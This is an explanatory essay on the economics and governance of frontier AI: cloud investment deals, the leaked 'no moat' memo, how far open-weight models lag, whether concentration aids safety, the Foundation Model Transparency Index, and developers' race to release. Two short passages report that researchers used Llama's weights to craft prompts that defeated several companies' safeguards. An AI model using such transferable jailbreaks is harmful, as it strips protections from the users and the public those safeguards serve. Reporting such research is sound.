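For several years a newcomer could learn much of the method from the leaders' publications. Google researchers described the Transformer in a public paper in 2017. The next year Google released BERT, a language model built on that design, and other companies and universities responded with many open models. By 2023 the leaders were withholding such information. OpenAI gave no technical details of GPT-4, and Google did not disclose the size or architecture of PaLM 2. After the success of ChatGPT, Google also began to hold back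 research papers until it had turned the ideas into products.

Secrecy of this kind raises a newcomer's fixed costs. When a paper explains which methods worked, its readers can skip the experiments that failed. Without the paper, a new developer has to pay to repeat those experiments or hire someone who saw them fail, and such hiring worsens the shortage of experienced people. Secrecy also protects leading firms that have no patents or exclusive supplies.

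### Investments and cloud contracts

However, investors could access some of the developers' secrets. Vertical integration means that one company, or several bound together by contract, controls successive stages of production. Google designed its own chips, trained models on them and put the models into Gmail and its other products. OpenAI and Anthropic had few or no data centres of their own, so they arranged something similar with the large cloud companies, which rent out computing power.

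The fullest public account of these arrangements is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, an FTC staff report published in January 2025. The FTC can legally require companies to provide information for a general study without accusing them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used this power on five companies and obtained internal documents about three partnerships.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Cloud spending the developer promised in return |
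|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money thus went back to the investors. FTC staff called this circular spending and noted that it could reduce an investor's risk. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that if its partner failed, it could rent the servers to others or use them itself. The minimum that Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend with Google was more than Google had invested, but Anthropic would have needed to rent computing power from somebody anyway.

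Under these contracts, developers received discounted computing power during a severe shortage and access to the cloud companies' business customers. In exchange, the cloud companies received shares or rights to revenue and, in some cases, a say in the developer's plans. At least one developer effectively could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

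Some investors also gained access to their partners' models, training methods or code while building competing models. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until it had a competitive model. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, publicly claimed that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft could continue the work alone because it had the necessary rights, staff, computing power and data.

A cloud company that owns part of one developer has a reason to give that developer's rivals less computing power or worse terms. The staff did not show that this had happened, but they found that supply was tight. In 2023 one of the cloud companies admitted internally that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing power. Partners also face difficulties in moving to another cloud. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, and changes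 to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google each rent out chips of their own design that no other cloud company offers, so a developer that builds its software around them must rewrite part of it before moving.

Large companies could also hire a rival's leaders without buying the company. Between March and August 2024, Microsoft hired the chief executive of Inflection, Amazon hired the chief executive of Adept, and Google rehired the chief executive of Character.AI, each as part of a wider deal with the start-up.

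The staff said they were not judging whether anyone had broken the law, and they left the effect on competition to a fuller study. They had evidence from the partners but not from the developers and cloud companies that might have lost business. *Cloud and Competition Policy*, a 2025 article from the law firm Troutman, called the study's significance under the Trump administration uncertain.

The worry that developers would be trapped with one cloud supplier now looks partly out of date. OpenAI described Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and again in 2023. By 2026 it was also renting computing capacity from Oracle and the smaller firm CoreWeave, and had signed contracts with Google and Amazon. This makes OpenAI more independent of Microsoft, but most of its suppliers are still large technology companies.

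### The "no moat" memo

At least one engineer inside those companies doubted that the barriers would hold. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 4 May 2023, reproduced a leaked internal Google memo. Fortune (2023) identified the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, the investors' term for a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. He also argued that people working with freely available models would overtake both companies.

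He based the argument on the previous two months. In February, Meta had released LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, to researchers only, and its weights leaked within about a week. For the first time, hobbyists had a capable foundation model. They could also afford to modify it, thanks to a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all 16 million numbers. LoRA leaves them unchanged and learns a correction, the product of a 4,000 × 8 table and an 8 × 4,000 table, which together contain only 64,000 numbers. People could combine and share these corrections, so improvements accumulated within days.

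University researchers produced the chatbots Vicuna and Koala for about $300 and $100 respectively. When people compared answers from Koala and ChatGPT, more than half the time they either preferred Koala's or had no preference. Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He thought secrecy was useless as a defence, because Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and took their knowledge with them. He considered Meta the likely winner, because it could use everything that outsiders built on its design.

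Few informed readers accepted the memo's whole argument. Patel and Ahmad stated in their introduction that they disagreed with it. According to The Verge's *That Google memo about having “no moat” in AI was real*, Demis Hassabis said the memo was probably genuine but rejected its conclusions. Vipra and Korinek cited later research finding that "imitation models", which developers train on a stronger model's outputs, copied that model's performance on general questions but lacked its breadth and depth. They agreed with Sernau, however, that trade secrets might matter less than control of the surrounding products and services.

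Sernau's cost comparison also left out the largest item. Koala cost $100 only because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA, which left the hobbyists with an *F* of almost zero in the formula. Cheap fine-tuning would spread the benefits of a foundation model widely, but it would not fund the development of the next one.

### What happened after the memo

Training kept getting more expensive. Vipra and Korinek's revision put the cost of Google's Gemini at about $630 million. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the cost of models then in training at close to $1 billion each, and expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. That sum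 covers serving users as well as training, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figures.

The group of companies at the frontier grew between early 2024 and the spring of 2026. In early 2024, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored almost nine points above the next best on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The best models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta released in the spring of 2026 scored within about four points of one another on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The companies that joined the leading group were existing giants and start-ups that the giants had financed, as one would expect if the main barrier was money.

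Open-weight models followed close behind the frontier but did not overtake it. In a later comparison, SemiAnalysis gave Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not OpenAI's best model at the time. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3, from a Chinese developer, had nearly caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. In 2026 Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months, compared with three in an earlier measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days.

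Other tests suggest a longer delay. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Open models lagged by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide because public questions can end up in training data, though there were only eight private tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in computer security skills. Sernau was therefore right that a technical lead would not last long, but wrong to think the leaders would stop renewing it.

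The followers managed this with surprisingly little computing power. Epoch AI estimated that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over a quarter of its estimate for GPT-4, which was released three years earlier. Yet Kimi K2.5 is a far better model. Although Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data on chip owners, they produced many of the strongest open-weight models. Scarce computing power is evidently a much greater obstacle to leading than to following, as Vipra and Korinek had expected.

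Sernau's prediction about customers failed most clearly. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on one widely used index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, had an incentive to present open models favourably. Judging by its figures, a careful buyer could often have saved money, but customers still paid for closed models in enormous numbers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. In September 2024 the company had been discussing a valuation of $40 billion.

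One likely reason is that the most recent few months of progress matter a lot for long, difficult work. Mozilla found that open and closed models could both do tasks that take a person less than about eight hours, but only closed models could do tasks of eight to twelve hours. Open models would reach that level about four months later. Epoch AI attributed much of the growth in demand to programming and to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's growth shows that OpenAI's early start did not protect it from a rival with comparable resources.

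Ownership of computing power is more concentrated than model development. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five best-equipped frontier developers used less than half of the total, and OpenAI used only 10–15%. Much of the rest went to other companies' models and to older uses such as selecting advertisements.

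OpenAI and Anthropic, however, were taking a growing share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI considered a deliberately simple case in which the two companies start with 20% of the total and quadruple their supply each year, while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI did not present this as a forecast, because annual spending on chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion and might not keep growing at that pace. Rivals had also begun to depend on one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, Elon Musk's competing AI company.

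### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Some people who worry about catastrophic accidents see an advantage in this concentration. A developer that expects a competitor to release first has a reason to cut its testing short. Having fewer competitors reduces this pressure and leaves officials with fewer companies to watch. If one responsible company were well ahead of the others, it could wait while society worked out the rules.

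Economists would add that a large company bears more of the cost of its own mistakes. Suppose an accident frightens customers away from AI and costs the industry $100 billion in sales. A developer with a tenth of the market loses $10 billion, and its competitors lose the rest. A monopolist would lose the full amount, so it should be willing to pay more to prevent the accident. This reasoning is much weaker for accidents that injure people who were never customers, because even a monopolist bears little of that cost unless a court or legislature makes it pay.

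Concentration may not make AI development safer if several strong competitors remain. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT pushed Google, a far larger company, to release its own products faster. In 2026, frontier development is concentrated enough to worry a competition regulator, but the developers are still rapidly buying more computing power to get ahead of one another. The argument that concentration improves safety requires either a single careful leader or an agreement among the few leading developers.

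Vipra and Korinek also argued that concentration could speed up dangerous development. High profits would let the leaders pay for larger training runs sooner, and their buying power would help them secure scarce chips and staff. More capable models could do more damage when they failed. Monopolists usually sell less and charge more, which would limit the harm from a flawed product, but this offered little reassurance in 2023 because developers were giving their chatbots away.

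The other danger is that thousands of companies building on the same foundation model can all inherit its errors. Vipra and Korinek imagined a model that misjudges demand for consumer goods because it has learned stereotypes about men and women. A single shop that made this mistake would lose some sales, but if most manufacturers and retailers relied on the same model, the economy could produce too much of some goods and too little of others. An attacker who tampered with the model's training data would affect every product built on it. The developer could also cause widespread disruption by withdrawing access.

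More suppliers would help only if their models failed in different ways, which is not guaranteed. In 2023 researchers used the published weights of Llama to write prompts that bypassed the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, which three separate companies had trained. Open release does not guarantee variety either. Hobbyists and companies produced many versions of Llama, any of which could carry a flaw from Meta's original weights.

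## How little developers disclosed, and why more was demanded

Outsiders can judge whether two models are likely to share a flaw only if they know what data and methods each was built with. In 2023 nobody outside OpenAI and its partners knew this about GPT-4, the most capable model on the market. Critics came to see this secrecy as a problem in itself, and in October a group of university researchers measured its extent.

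### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* has little more than two sentences on how OpenAI made the model. OpenAI trained GPT-4, a Transformer, to predict the next token, using public data, such as text from the internet, and data licensed from other companies. It then fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI gave no more details, citing competition and safety.

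The GPT-4 Technical Report did not explain which of the withheld details would be dangerous to publish and which would merely help rivals. The distinction matters because a threat to the public might justify secrecy that a company's wish to stay ahead would not. OpenAI also planned to share more details with third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh safety and competition against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI would choose these advisers itself, so the plan provided neither public transparency nor oversight by an authority.

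The report gave much more detail about what GPT-4 could do. The model scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth, but it still invented facts and made reasoning errors. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, credits the report with setting a precedent by presenting test scores, safety information and limitations together. That praise is fair, but none of this information explains how OpenAI produced the model.

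OpenAI published a chart showing that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. The chart gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see that the prediction had worked but not how much compute GPT-4 had used.

Researchers had to guess at what developers did not disclose. A typical guess appears in *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a paper from the same month, which speculates that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The reason given is that one possible size for GPT-4 would otherwise have required about 28 trillion tokens of training text, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3.

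OpenAI had previously disclosed more about its models. It published GPT-3's size in 2020, and in 2022 it released the weights of Whisper, a speech recognition model, along with many details of how it worked. Other groups disclosed more than OpenAI had, including their training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its GPT-NeoX model and the Pile, the text collection used to train it. BigScience, an international collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, released the weights and training data of its multilingual model BLOOM.

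Developers had not always been open before, however. In 2022, Google published a paper on how it had trained its language model Chinchilla but gave outsiders no access to the model. OpenAI later sold access to GPT-4 but kept its training method secret. In *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the researcher Rishi Bommasani said that companies in the field were becoming less transparent.

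### The case for public disclosure

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and colleagues argued that developers should be more open, first because the public can hold a company responsible only for conduct it can see. In *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, an article introducing the index, they asked who builds the datasets behind these models and how much those workers earn. They feared that AI developers would repeat the pattern of social media companies, which had disclosed little about how they moderated posts or shared users' data until serious harm had occurred.

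A more encouraging example came from Princeton University, where researchers exposed how advertisers used cookies, small files stored by a web browser, to follow people from one website to another. Some companies then stopped the practice, and new privacy tools appeared. The researchers did not need anyone's cooperation, because a browser can detect cookies. But nobody can obtain a list of a model's training data by questioning the model, so outsiders depend much more on what the developer chooses to reveal.

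Scientists need that information to check a developer's claims. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of exam questions it has never seen, but 20 of the 100 questions on an exam were in its training data. If it has memorised those 20, it will score 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68, and the exam will overstate its ability. OpenAI checked GPT-4 for this problem and found a minority of its exam questions in the training data. It ran each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. It also found that parts of another set of tests had entered the training data by mistake, and left that set out of its results. This was good practice, but only OpenAI could run the check or confirm that it had been thorough. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it examined adequately disclosed such overlap.

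Customers, such as a hospital or bank that builds a product on a foundation model, need to know the model's weaknesses, whether the developer will change it without notice, and how long it will remain available. Only half of the ten developers that Bommasani and colleagues studied had published a policy on withdrawing old models. Customers can demand information because they provide the revenue. The three most transparent companies of 2025 all sold mainly to businesses, which suggests that such demands work. However, none of the three was a frontier developer, so they may also have had fewer secrets worth protecting.

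Legislators need to know what developers already disclose to decide sensibly what to require. The European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the AI Act would have required a summary of copyrighted training data, a requirement that Bommasani and colleagues considered too vague. They also thought the draft paid too little attention to the people who label data and to the effects of models after release, two subjects on which developers disclosed almost nothing.

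### The case for secrecy

The commercial argument against disclosure is that a company has less reason to pay for research if its competitors can copy the results immediately. Bommasani and colleagues replied that most of the information they wanted was already public somewhere in the industry. For 82 of their 100 tests, at least one developer disclosed enough to pass, and for 71, at least two did, apparently without serious damage to the developers' business.

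This reply is more convincing for some kinds of information than for others. A rival gains little from knowing how much energy a training run used or what the data workers earned, but it might gain a lot from a list of data sources. Hugging Face was the only developer in the study that provided such a list, and its model came from a public research project with no commercial lead to protect. Its example does not show that OpenAI could have done the same without giving up a competitive advantage.

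Developers also had a legal motive for keeping their data secret, which OpenAI did not mention in its report. Authors and artists were suing over the use of their work, and a list of sources could serve as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues suspected that fear of litigation discouraged disclosure. In 2025, Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Such secrecy protects the company but also prevents people from finding out whether they have a claim.

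Safety is a good reason to withhold certain details. Anyone with an account could use a precise description of how to get past a model's safeguards, and details of a developer's computer security would help someone steal the model's weights. Full training instructions are less immediately dangerous, because following them for a model like GPT-4 would have cost more than $100 million, but a government or large company could afford that. None of these concerns applies to wages, electricity use, numbers of users or complaints procedures. OpenAI's single sentence about safety therefore covered far more information than the safety argument supports. Bommasani and colleagues asked developers to state which subjects they were withholding and to give a reason for each. The answers would have shown which omissions safety could justify.

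Some critics doubt that disclosure achieves much even when it is harmless. Few people read technical documents, and a company can publish many of them to avoid stricter rules, a tactic that the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute calls "transparency-washing". Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged this, and also that the benefits of transparency are diffuse, indirect and hard to measure. The cookie research suggests that a few expert readers may be enough if they can publicise what they find. But it also suggests that disclosure has to include facts a company would prefer to hide, which a voluntary report can easily omit.

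Paperwork might also burden small developers more than large ones, though experience with the EU AI Act, which now requires a public summary of training data, points the other way. In *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an analysis for Tech Policy Press, reviewers graded five published summaries. Those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss public model Apertus passed comfortably, and the only failure was Microsoft's summary for its Phi model. Evidently a small team can do the work. Microsoft had enough staff to do it well, but may have had more to lose by doing so.

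### What the public needs and what a regulator needs

A developer can keep a detail from the public and still give it to an authority that must keep it confidential. Officials deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release may need the full results of weapons-related tests, a list of unrepaired weaknesses and an account of how the developer guards the weights. Publishing all of that would be reckless. Most citizens and customers need only a general account of the risks and test results, along with plain facts about how the company handles their data and what they can do if the model harms them.

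An authority can also compel a company to answer, as the FTC did in its study of the cloud partnerships. This power is the main advantage of regulatory visibility over voluntary publication. Regulatory visibility also largely meets the objections about misuse and theft, provided the authority can keep its files secure.

Confidential reporting to officials does not replace public transparency, because the public can't tell whether officials understood a report or acted on it. If the companies have captured the regulator, secrecy makes the capture harder to detect. Independent scientists, who often notice problems that officials miss, can't read the reports either.

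*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, December 2026) pointed out that developers already have to work out the compute used to train their models for regulatory reporting, and could publish it the same day. None of the companies behind the leading models does so, although Altman had recently promised that OpenAI would be "extremely transparent". Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, so if the estimate is 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. For about half of the models in Ritchie's data, researchers can't produce even a rough estimate.

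Ritchie wanted the figure because it would help show how fast AI might advance. If progress comes mainly from more computing power, it can go only as fast as companies build chip factories, data centres and electricity grids. If it comes mainly from better methods, it could speed up with little warning. A few regulators may be able to tell which is happening, but other people also have to make decisions about careers, investments and votes. One reader objected that companies might count operations in different ways, but that is a reason to agree on a counting rule rather than to publish nothing.

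### How the 2023 index worked

Bommasani and colleagues, from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Princeton, went beyond general complaints about secrecy by scoring ten companies on transparency. They assessed the flagship models of AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Inflection, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. Seven of the companies had their headquarters in the United States and none had them in East Asia, where the researchers found that important developers often published too little to assess.

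The researchers scored each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, which they called indicators, and gave one point for each yes. Thirty-two of the questions concerned the inputs to a model, such as data, labour and compute; 33 concerned the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks; and 35 concerned its distribution and use.

The researchers used only information that developers had made public by 15 September 2023. For each indicator, they searched the company's documents in a fixed order, and two of them scored it independently, recording their source and reasoning. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores. This was good but not perfect, since two people scoring at random with the same majority of no answers would have agreed about half the time. The pairs then discussed the nearly 150 remaining cases until they settled on a score.

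Each company received its scores and had two weeks to contest them. All ten replied, and eight objected to an average of 8.75 specific scores each. These objections raised the eight companies' totals by an average of only 1.25 points. A company could gain a point only by citing something it had published before the deadline, so it could not improve its score by releasing new information.

The indicator for compute usage shows how strict the scoring could be. To earn the point, a developer had to state the total compute used to build the model, correct to one significant figure, and say whether the total included experiments or only a single training run. All ten companies scored zero. Meta had published the numbers needed to estimate Llama 2's total but not the total itself, while OpenAI had published neither. Meta did earn four of the seven points for compute, on related matters such as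 energy use and carbon emissions. Yes-or-no scoring is easy to apply consistently, but on this indicator it gave near-complete disclosure the same score as no disclosure.

### What the scores showed

The average score was 37. Meta scored highest with 54, followed by Hugging Face with 53 and OpenAI with 48, and Amazon scored lowest with 12. Only Meta and Hugging Face satisfied more than half of the indicators. The table shows the percentage of available points that four of the ten flagship models earned on selected subjects, along with the average for all ten.

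| Subject | Llama 2 (Meta) | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | PaLM 2 (Google) | Claude 2 (Anthropic) | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| People who label or create data | 29% | 14% | 0% | 29% | 17% |
| Compute | 57% | 14% | 14% | 0% | 17% |
| Capabilities | 60% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| Risks | 57% | 57% | 29% | 29% | 24% |
| Safeguards in the model | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 26% |
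| Rules for users | 40% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 44% |
| Effects after release | 14% | 14% | 14% | 0% | 11% |

Developers were most open about what their models did well. OpenAI earned every available point for disclosing capabilities, but only two of the ten companies gave the public clear demonstrations of their models' limitations. No company published how many people its model affected, or in which industries or countries, and none revealed the copyright status of its training data.

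Three of the developers (Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI) had released their flagship models' weights. On average they earned 53% of the points for inputs, compared with 9% for the seven developers of closed models. Even without the three closed developers that earned no points for inputs, the other four averaged only about 16%. The gap was much smaller for information about the model (51% compared with 39%) and for its use (49% compared with 43%).

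The figures for use are the most surprising, because closed developers did not share with the public information they could collect. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can observe what customers do with it, whereas Meta can't observe what people do with Llama 2 on their own machines.

### The objection from open developers

Some developers of open models thought the index still scored closed ones too generously. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), written for EleutherAI by Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, argued that the index mainly measured how well a company documented a commercial product. Releasing weights and training data, which they considered the most important forms of openness, could earn only three points unavailable to a closed model. They estimated that a project focused on releasing its model,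 data and evaluation methods could score as low as 30.

GPT-4, for example, earned half of the index's points for methods because OpenAI had named the stages of training and their purposes, information that fits in about two sentences. A researcher who wanted to reproduce the model would learn nothing useful from it. The critics at EleutherAI thought that GPT-4 deserved a zero from a scientist's point of view. They also objected that the index gave credit for writing about possible harms, which they compared to calling a gun company more transparent because it hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries.

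Several questions made little sense for a research project. Hugging Face lost points on BLOOMZ, a later version of BLOOM, for not reporting how many people the model affected, although anyone could download it and use it privately. The critics' corrected score for BLOOMZ was 85. They acknowledged that they had either worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. Two of the index's researchers had contributed to the original BLOOM.

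Much of this dispute is about whom transparency should serve. A scientist benefits most from weights and data, while a hospital that rents a model may care more about a change log and a complaints procedure. The index combined both kinds of information into one total, so a company could score 48 with disclosures that were useful to customers and almost useless to scientists. The scores for separate subjects are more informative than the ranking that most people saw.

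The critics at EleutherAI also predicted that companies would hire staff to write documents that earned points without revealing much. The later editions partly test this prediction.

### The 2024 and 2025 editions

The second edition appeared in May 2024 and the third in December 2025. The average score rose sharply in the second and fell sharply in the third, but the scores are hard to compare because the researchers changed how they collected evidence each time and rewrote the questions in 2025.

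| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Evidence | Public documents that the researchers found | Reports that the companies submitted | Reports from 7 companies; researchers gathered the evidence on 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | New set of 100 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit a report addressing every indicator, and then published the reports. Companies could therefore earn points by disclosing information for the first time, which they did for an average of 16.6 indicators each. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to these new disclosures. Some were substantial, such as AI21 Labs' statement that it had used 6.00 × 10²³ operations to train its model, a kind of figure that no company had given in 2023. Other points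 were easier to earn, as when several companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create data. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, but OpenAI gained only one.

Wan and colleagues made the third edition harder by adding questions about how companies acquire data, what people use the models for and how companies monitor them after release. According to the project's official page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they also tightened several existing indicators to require that disclosures be useful. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI appeared for the first time, while five companies from the previous edition did not return.

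The title of the researchers' own summary, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), therefore oversimplifies the evidence. The average score fell from 58 to 40.69 partly because the questions were harder and partly because new companies were included. Midjourney and xAI scored only 14 each, but leaving them out would raise the average only to about 45.5, so they don't account for most of the fall. The best evidence of a real decline is that companies stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for instance, reported its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but later stopped. The published averages don't show how much of the fall came from withdrawals like these.

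Meta, the leader in 2023, fell from 60 to 31 points in the latest edition, and the French developer Mistral lost 37 points. OpenAI lost 14, Google six, Anthropic five and Amazon two. IBM scored 95, the index's highest score ever, and met six indicators that no other company met. The gap between IBM and Meta evidently reflects a business decision, because both could afford to write a good report.

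Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and the three lowest scorers (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) had not submitted one. The researchers gathered evidence on those three themselves, using AI agents to help with the search and checking every result by hand. A missing report does not fully explain a low score, however, because Anthropic had not submitted one either, yet it disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and more.

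The five companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggested that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have no incentive to earn a very high one. This is plausible, though DeepSeek and Alibaba, which were not members, also finished there. The members may simply have faced the same commercial and legal pressures as other large developers.

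The link between open weights and transparency had also weakened. Two open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, while three more influential ones, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. In 2026 Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires of open-source AI.

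No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, so articles from that year that give an average of 40 are quoting the December 2025 edition.

### What a disclosure score cannot show

A high score is not evidence of good conduct. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, a developer that openly paid its data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, but one that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it would not. A company could also earn the point for labour protections by admitting that it had none. The researchers defended this approach because people can criticise a bad practice once they know about it, but it means the worst employer could rank first for transparency.

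The index also does not measure whether a model is safe. A company could earn points by describing a dangerous model, its failed tests and its weak safeguards, while a company with a much safer model would earn none if it disclosed nothing. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14 because IBM disclosed more, and a customer would still have to read the disclosures to judge whether either company's models are safe.

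The researchers also had no way to check whether companies were telling the truth. They awarded points for explicit statements and did not inspect training data, visit the offices where people label it or repeat a company's safety tests, so a false statement about energy use would have earned the same point as a true one. They generally gave companies the benefit of the doubt, often rounding up when a disclosure deserved about half a point. In some cases a company could earn a point by stating that it did not share certain information and explaining why.

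Only someone with access to the model or the company's records can test such statements. In 2023 none of the ten developers had published an outside assessment of whether its safeguards worked. By 2025 some companies let outside evaluators examine models before release, but most published too little about their own tests for anyone else to repeat them.

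## Why cooperation was urged, and the voluntary promises that followed

For most of 2023, no American or European law required a developer to let outsiders test a model before release. Anyone who wanted to check a company's claims needed its cooperation, and officials and researchers spent much of the year asking for it. They wanted developers to work with governments, because companies knew things about their models that no government did. They also wanted developers to work with one another, because no company wanted to slow down alone and a danger one company found might concern them all.

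### What the companies knew

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it announced the model. In the meantime, its staff and more than 50 outside experts it had chosen tested whether GPT-4 would help with dangerous tasks such as making weapons or breaking into computers. No government had a right to the results, and few governments could have repeated the tests, since most of the people who knew how to run them worked for developers. Britain began to recruit its own team only in 2023.

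Officials who have never examined AI products still have to write rules for them, and the companies advising these officials prefer some rules to others. Cooperation helps only if officials can check some of what the companies tell them.

### The cost of slowing down alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each finished a model and must choose between testing it for six more months and releasing it immediately. The market is worth $10 billion in profit. If the companies release at the same time, they split it equally. If one releases first, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Each untested release also costs both companies an expected $2 billion, because an accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry. These figures are invented. The table shows each company's profit in billions of dollars, with A's first.

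| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A releases at once | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A earns $6 billion by releasing at once and $5 billion by testing. If B releases at once, A earns $1 billion by doing the same and nothing by testing. A therefore earns more by releasing at once whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release at once and earn $1 billion each, when they could have earned $5 billion each by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

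If *L* is the expected loss to each company from one untested release, A's gain from hurrying is the same in both columns:

$$(8 - L) - 5 = (5 - 2L) - (2 - L) = 3 - L$$

A company that estimated *L* at more than $3 billion would test without any agreement. One that estimated it at $2 billion would hurry, even after promising to test, unless breaking the promise cost more than the $1 billion it stood to gain. Someone would have to notice the breach and make the company pay for it, perhaps in fines or lost customers.

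Real companies sometimes hold back alone. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But Anthropic's experience fits the table better. In September 2023 it promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

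### Dangers common to all developers

Researchers used Llama's weights to write prompts that showed one trick can defeat several companies' safeguards. A developer that finds such a weakness in its own model has probably found one in its competitors' models too. If it says nothing, its competitors stay exposed until they or an attacker find the flaw.

Sharing a warning of this kind is much less of a burden on a company than delaying a product, and competitors can share their own warnings in return. As one would expect, information sharing proved easier to arrange than delays.

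### The calls for cooperation

The pause letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt that would "include all key actors", because any developer left out would have gained six months on the others. No developer announced a halt. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but nobody outside the company could verify this. Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared.

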